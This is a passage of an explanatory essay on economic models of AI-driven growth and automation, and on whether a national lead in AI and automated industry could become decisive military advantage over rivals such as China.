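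At the computer industry's automation rate, Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback, is about 2. In a simple calculation with feedback this strong, income reaches infinity in 23 years, but in the full model it takes about 40 years because the remaining human tasks slow growth.

The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the real rate, so its 2060 date is better read as 40 years after the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017. If that began in 2030, the explosion would come around 2070. The computer industry's past pace need not be a maximum, because people still did much of its research and skilled work in those years, and AI that could do such work might automate tasks considerably faster.

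### Which tasks will be last

Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably still do for several decades: helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at any of these tasks that are necessary for growth. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 and thinks nearly all of the disagreement with Jones is about when general-purpose robots will arrive.

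The blogger is probably right about the source of the disagreement but too confident about the date, because factory robots are still slow and inflexible. Working prototypes can also take a long time to spread. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they first completed a long desert race organised by the American military.

Cost is one reason for such delays. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the fixed cost of training an AI system for a particular job, which a large firm can spread over far more work than a small one. It projects that by 2035 automation using computer vision will reach only 23 per cent of American firms, but that those firms will employ 60 per cent of workers. Toyota may therefore automate a task long before a local repair shop does.

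Researchers might also focus on the tasks that limit the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once rather than targeting the bottlenecks. In practice, if only a shortage of electricians were limiting factory construction, anyone who built a robot electrician could make a fortune. Coey also notes that the model has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and that AI may make research itself more productive. But Coey hasn't built a model with these features, so the size of the effect is unknown.

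Money doesn't always solve a hard problem quickly, and physical work may be especially hard to automate. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be difficult for machines, while tasks people find difficult, such as chess and algebra, tend to be easy for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this paradox to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any work, given enough computing power.

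In Bara's example, a computer needs ten million times as much computing to do an hour of physical work as an hour of cognitive work, and the supply of computing grows by about 22 per cent a year. Computers can replace all cognitive workers after 11.5 years and physical workers after about 92 years. Between those two points, half of all income goes to people doing physical work.

The dates can't be used as forecasts. Bara takes an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second and uses it as the capacity per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting for this would cut the wait for physical automation from 92 years to about six. The example also assumes only half a million workers, and a realistic workforce would push the date back by decades. More basically, robots may be limited by something other than computing, such as hands that wear out or can't feel what they are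 holding.

Bara's growth formula is more useful. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical work is exactly 1, so even if people always had to do the physical work, output would grow at half the rate of computing, or about 10 per cent a year. If σ were 0.3, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at physical work, about 1 per cent a year. Economists who agree that people will always have to do this work could therefore still disagree about growth because they assume different values of σ.

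### Low estimates and the replies to them

Economists often reach low forecasts by asking what would happen if some part of the economy became free. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP and find that an unlimited supply would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if it is 0.5, and 3.4-fold if it is 0.75.

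Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites a similar result from an essay Jones published this summer. In that essay, cognitive work makes up half of all inputs, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 per cent. The blog adds that changes of this size would take a few decades. It also notes that computing became about 100 million times cheaper after the early 1970s, but American growth did not rise above its usual 2 per cent.

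These calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle, as in the middle column of the ten-task table, but most office workers who lost their jobs to AI would look for other work. Suppose cognitive workers, manual workers and machines each account for a third of GDP, σ is 0.3, and all the cognitive workers move to manual jobs and do them as well as the people already there. Output would then rise by nearly half, even without any new machines. That is more than twice the original estimate, but it is still a gain in the level of output rather than in its growth rate.

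Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of less than 0.1 points a year is lower still, partly because he assumes AI will be worth using in tasks that make up only 4.6 per cent of GDP. By ChatGPT's count, ordinary automation has taken over about 16 per cent of the remaining human tasks every ten years, so Acemoglu's figure implies that AI will automate less than earlier machines did. That was a defensible guess about the chatbots of 2024, but AI has since improved so much that the estimate is mainly of historical interest.

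Official statistics can't yet show how wrong it was. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised national figures were beginning to show gains from AI, but Carollo and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to older causes.

A different reply is that AI will speed up research, and that advances in one field will speed up others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips make software cheaper to develop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of such fields, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

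Links between fields can make progress accelerate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in software helps programmers make a further 7 per cent improvement, which leads to another 4.9 per cent, and so on. The improvements shrink each time and add up to about 33 per cent. If the original improvement also leads to better chips, and those allow another 4 per cent improvement in software, the second round totals 11 per cent, and each later round is larger than the one before.

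In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that growth explodes within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti dispute something close to that condition, so the simulation shows that an early explosion is possible but not that it is likely. Steelworks and power stations would also need time to use the new ideas, as American steelmakers did with the minimill.

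Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that a single feedback loop would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating: about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for making more chips. The most promising loop also has some of the longest lead times, because making more chips means building more chip plants.

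Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in their review of growth models. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. For physical industry, when robots can staff a factory therefore matters more than when AI can do science.

### What sets the growth rate

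While people still do some tasks, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model depends mainly on how fast the list of human tasks shrinks. If capital's share of income is steady, and leaving aside other influences on productivity, income per person grows at about

growth = people's rate of improvement + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The division by (1 − σ) is there because workers crowd into the tasks that are left, which raises output more when tasks can partly replace one another. The table uses a σ of 0.3 and leaves out people's own improvement.

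| Time for the list of human tasks to halve | x | Growth from automation |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years (American business since 1950) | 1.7% a year | 2.4% a year |
| 17 years (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 4.2% a year | 6% a year |
| 5 years | 14% a year | 20% a year |

The speed of automation matters more here than the exact value of σ. If the list of human tasks halved every five years, growth would be 14 per cent a year even with σ at zero. But the stock of machines would have to grow about as fast as output. Otherwise firms would have to spread their machines more thinly over newly automated tasks, a problem Jones and Tonetti call capital depletion. They calculate that the overall productivity of American business capital fell by 1 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, even though machines improved, because capital had to cover more tasks.

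Once machines do everything, the list of human tasks is empty and x no longer matters. Output is then proportional to the stock of capital in both Jones and Tonetti's model and Binder's. A simplified version of the growth rate is

growth = share of output invested / (capital ÷ yearly output) − rate at which capital wears out

Jones and Tonetti assume that people always invest 20 per cent of output, that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and that capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output. If machines could do everything but these numbers stayed the same, growth would be only 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. Investing half of output would raise it to 15 per cent. If the economy also needed capital worth only one year of output, growth would be 45 per cent, which is within Binder's range.

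This difference between the two calculations partly explains why Binder's rates are so high. But low investment would delay fast growth by much less than slow automation would. If machines improved by 10 per cent a year, as in the computer version of the forecast, growth after full automation would rise from 3 to 20 per cent in about 11 years, even with investment fixed at 20 per cent.

Changing the assumed date of full automation could easily shift the forecasts by several decades. Suppose people still do 19 per cent of tasks now, as ChatGPT estimated for 2023, and robots and AI cut this to 1 per cent by 2035. The share of tasks done by people would shrink by about 33 per cent a year, and Jones and Tonetti's formula would give growth of about 47 per cent a year if the stock of machines could keep up. Using the optimists' date in the sceptics' model gives growth nearly as fast as Binder's.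 But if the last essential tasks still need people in 2060, Binder's maximum rate doesn't apply until then.

The two models also count different tasks. Jones and Tonetti's economy produces a single good, which people consume, invest or spend on research, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows the production of machine tools. Binder's accounts include only what industry needs to expand. Of Jones and Tonetti's five examples, only rewiring buildings and negotiating deals are obviously necessary for building more factories. An economy that still needed people for care and teaching might therefore have modest GDP growth while its output of steel, machines and weapons doubled every few years. But robots would have to master awkward industrial jobs such as wiring, maintenance and repair, which are among those they now do worst.

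## Whether a lead in AI becomes a decisive military lead

An economy that doubled its output of steel and machines every few years could also double its output of weapons. Binder argues that a lead in AI could turn into military dominance in this way. Once machines replace workers, a country can keep reinvesting its output in new factories, so it compounds. The country can then use part of that output to make more weapons than any rival. It also needs fewer soldiers, so a small country with automated industry could field more firepower than a populous one without it. Kokotajlo says in his 80,000 Hours interview that if China built such an industry and the United States didn't, the United States would lose wars.

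### The arithmetic of a head start

If output doubles every T years, a country that starts L years before an equal rival produces 2^(L/T) times as much by the time the rival starts. With a doubling time of one year, a two-year head start gives it four times the rival's output. If the rival then grows just as fast, the ratio stays at four.

A country that starts with a third of its rival's output needs about 1.6 doublings to catch up, assuming the rival's output stays constant. The table compares three growth rates. The middle one is based on Binder's estimate of how long the first doubling of electricity output would take. The slowest comes from simulations by the research organisation RAND, in which AI agents add 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth.

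| Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year head start | Time to overtake a rival three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times the output | 1.6 years |
| 4.3 years | 1.4 times | 6.8 years |
| 18 years | 1.08 times | 29 years |

Whether a two-year lead in AI lets the smaller country outproduce the larger one depends on how fast output grows. Suppose the larger country starts two years later and then grows at the same rate. If output doubles every year, the smaller country is already producing a third more than its rival when the rival starts, and it stays ahead. If output doubles every 4.3 years, it is producing less than half as much as its rival at that point and never catches up.

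### American and Chinese industry

China starts with a larger industrial base than the United States. It accounts for about 28 per cent of world manufacturing by value added, compared with 17 per cent for the United States, according to World Bank data cited in Aris's *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (2026). ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) cites a United Nations projection that the American share will fall to 11 per cent by 2030.

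Physical output is much more lopsided. The table's 2025 figures come from worldsteel (2026) for steel, from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* for robots, and from JSEA's *Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*, a report by Japan's ship exporters, for ships. JSEA does not list the United States separately but includes it in a group of countries that together built 3 per cent of the world's tonnage.

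| | China | United States | Ratio | Doublings needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing | 28% | 17% | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Industrial robots installed | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Crude steel, million tonnes | 961 | 82 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Share of new ship tonnage | 53% | under 3% | over 17 | over 4 |

The United States would need under four years to match China's current steel output if US production doubled every year, but about 15 years if it doubled every 4.3 years.

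None of these measures translates directly into weapons. Much of China's steel goes into buildings, and a missile needs little of it. The shipbuilding figures cover merchant ships, but a country with many shipyards can repair and replace a fleet more easily in a long war. MarineLink's *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates* (2026) reports that Chinese yards won 74 per cent of the past year's orders, measured by tonnage adjusted for the work involved. OECD (2026) reports that the number of active commercial yards in the United States has fallen by more than 70 per cent since 1975. An American expansion would therefore have to start by building yards.

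Allies considerably narrow the United States' industrial gap with China. South Korea and Japan together built 42 per cent of the world's new shipping tonnage. China made twelve times as much steel as the United States alone, but less than three times the 351 million tonnes that the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea made together. But Korean and Japanese yards are within range of Chinese missiles, and allies may decide to stay out of a war.

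### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for complete world domination. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could gain that advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

Equal growth rates would leave countries' relative sizes unchanged, but Forethought expects growth after AGI to accelerate, with larger economies growing faster. It uses the formula

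Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another. By the time the formula sends the larger country's output to infinity, the smaller country's output has only doubled.

Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow as a single bloc. A country with a quarter of world output, like the United States, would fall behind if the other three-quarters traded with one another. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks this is possible, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

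Forethought considers copying a more serious obstacle. The leader has to invent each technology, while followers can buy a robot and take it apart. AI is also most valuable where it can direct workers and factories, most of which are outside the United States. German workers might follow instructions from American AI to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban some of the most profitable sales American companies could make. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying, most plausibly by an American-led alliance that extended today's controls on AI chips.

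A single company would find it even harder. By Forethought's figures, a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines would need to double them every month for nine months to exceed the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. But Forethought expects each doubling to take about a year at first.

### When a lead compounds

The economist Tobias Sytsma modelled the contest between copying and compounding for RAND. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their computing hardware. If hardware is plentiful and neither side gets any outside help, the main equations reduce to

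yearly change in quality gap = −a × quality gap + b × use gap

yearly change in use gap = −c × use gap + d × quality gap

Here a and c are the rates at which the quality gap and the use gap would close on their own, b measures how strongly wider use improves the leader's AI, and d measures how strongly better AI widens its use. The lead grows if b × d is greater than a × c. Suppose copying closes the quality gap by 20 per cent a year and the use gap by 10 per cent, so a × c is 0.02. If b and d are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows, even though copying is just as fast.

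Because nobody knows the real values, Sytsma ran thousands of simulations and found that both outcomes occur across a wide range of assumptions. Followers did far better if they responded while the gap was small. A late response could still work against a lead built on investment and wider use of AI, but rarely when AI was rapidly improving itself. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so it applies only after the long period of partial automation that Jones and Tonetti expect.

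### How an authoritarian state could catch up

In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. One way would be to invest more. If an automated economy needs capital worth only one year of output, Jones and Tonetti's growth formula gives annual growth of 15 per cent for a democracy that invests 20 per cent of its output and 45 per cent for an autocracy that invests half. If the two economies start out equal, a two-year head start puts the democracy 32 per cent ahead. The autocracy then catches up in about 1.2 years.

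In *Regimes and Industrialization*, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) compared most of the world's countries over 200 years and concluded that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may have a significant advantage. They suggest this is because autocrats benefit from rewarding a small business elite, fear losing power after a military defeat, and can seize land and suppress protests. An autocrat could have built the SunZia power line, for example, without 17 years of planning and permits.

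Forced investment can be wasted, as when China's government collected pots and pans during the Great Leap Forward and had people melt them in backyard furnaces to make steel. The historical comparison also mostly involves countries adopting industries that already existed elsewhere, which is easier than inventing a robot economy.

China's recent record makes the possibility harder to dismiss. Twenty years ago, few observers expected it to challenge America's technological lead, according to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025). IFR's *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy* reports that the country's current five-year plan directs AI research towards robots and other physical uses. Democracies can change course too, as America did in 1942, but usually only once they feel threatened.

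### Turning output into military strength

Countries usually spend only a small part of their output on weapons, so a weaker rival can respond by spending a larger share. A country that puts 20 per cent of its output into its armed forces can match one that has four times the output and spends 5 per cent. So the fourfold advantage in Binder's example might not be decisive. A hundredfold advantage would be, at least in a contest of production, because matching even 5 per cent of the stronger country's output would take five times the weaker country's entire output.

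Existing stocks delay the effect further. Suppose two rivals each own as many weapons as they make in 20 years, and one of them starts doubling its arms output every year. After two years it makes weapons four times as fast as its rival but owns only 11 per cent more. After five years it owns 2.6 times as many. Armies use up shells and small drones quickly, so stocks of these matter less, and output matters more in a long war than in a short one.

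Greater output does not guarantee victory either. In *Military Power* (2004), the strategist Stephen Biddle found that economic size, population and troop numbers predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. He gives more weight to how well armies use cover, spread out and coordinate their weapons. Motivation matters too. North Vietnam outlasted the United States despite having a vastly smaller economy. Robots might change this, because voters would probably tolerate losing machines for much longer than losing soldiers.

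### What a rival could do in the meantime

A rival could see new power stations and factories by satellite. If electricity output took four years to double, the rival would have several years to build up its own industry, cut off supplies or attack. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that a declining state might choose to fight early because nothing forces a rising rival to keep a promise not to exploit its future strength. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and expect states to sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens to dominate them.

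A government that can see a factory may still not know what it is for. A plant that makes robots for building houses looks much like one that makes them for war, so the government might hesitate to start a war over it. If the leader's output doubled every year, it would quadruple during two years of hesitation.

Stealing an advanced AI model could be faster than building one. Kokotajlo thinks it is "quite plausible" that China could steal the weights, the files that contain a trained model, from a leading American company. He says companies could make this harder by keeping research teams separate, but avoid doing so because it would slow them down. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to become rarer once AI does the research, since no human employees would know the secrets.

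A stolen model is most useful to a country that already has the factories. China could use a stolen American model in the world's largest manufacturing industry if it had enough chips to run it, whereas an American company that stole a Chinese model would still lack the shipyards. Weapons are harder to copy than software. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that even a country with stolen designs struggles to reproduce modern weapons, because they have become so complex and much of the knowledge needed to build them is tacit.

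Rivals could also use supply chains to respond. America needs Chinese rare-earth magnets, and advanced chip plants everywhere need Dutch machines. To illustrate what independence would involve, Forethought supposes that a break in trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the leader's output then doubled every year, it would recover in 1.6 years, and Forethought thinks the leader might accept that loss. If doubling took 4.3 years, recovery would take nearly seven, during which the leader would be poorer and might be at war.

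### Nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons could destroy its rival's cities even if the rival produced far more arms. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in 1989 that once both sides can retaliate after a nuclear attack, having more weapons brings little advantage. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimated that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, about a sixth of the American military stockpile. If a surprise attack and missile defences together stopped 99 per cent of them, six would still get through, even if the other side had made ten times as many tanks or drones.

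Deterrence protects a country's survival better than its other interests. A government is unlikely to invite its own destruction over a distant island or a blockade, so a rival with far more ships and drones might win a series of limited wars. The rival's lead would be decisive in those disputes but would not give it the world domination that Bostrom had in mind.

A big enough lead in output might eventually overcome deterrence as well. With a hundred times its rival's output, a country could afford dozens of interceptors for every incoming warhead. The rival could add warheads and decoys, which are usually cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, but not a hundred times cheaper. A fourfold lead is far too small, and a country whose output doubles every 4.3 years would need almost 29 years to grow a hundredfold.

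### Better weapons instead of more of them

AI might decide a conflict without mass production. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. The last century's progress included jet aircraft, stealth technology and the atomic bomb. At ten times the historical speed, the first bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

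Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long economies have taken to double. But a larger economy doesn't always have more advanced technology. China has 1.6 times America's manufacturing output, which by the same reasoning would put its technology about 20 years ahead of America's. The idea is more plausible for a future in which a larger economy can run proportionately more AI researchers.

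A formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 gives a rough idea of how much quality is worth. It applies to battles in which every weapon can aim at any enemy:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

Under Lanchester's square law, a country outnumbered four to one needs weapons that are each 16 times as effective as its opponent's to make up the difference. Guidance software may have raised Ukrainian drones' hit rate fivefold, which would make up for being outnumbered by a little over two to one. The law tends to exaggerate the value of numbers, because real forces can rarely all fire at once.

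A country can install new software in weapons it already owns, so better targeting or planning could reach thousands of drones within days, before a rival noticed any new factories. New hardware would take longer because engineers would have to test a new missile, for example, and build a line to produce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts much less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

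Cyber operations need even less industry. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because of its hacking abilities. An attack that shut down a rival's power grid and communications could be devastating if troops were ready to take advantage, but by itself it might only gain the attacker time. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

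The quickest route to a decisive advantage would be to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces harder to hide. AI could search satellite images and sonar recordings for every mobile launcher and submarine, and the missiles needed to hit them mostly exist already. But the attacker would have to find almost all of them at the same moment, and could never rehearse the attack against the real enemy. A government would need extraordinary confidence in its AI to take that risk, because any weapons that survived could be used against its own cities.
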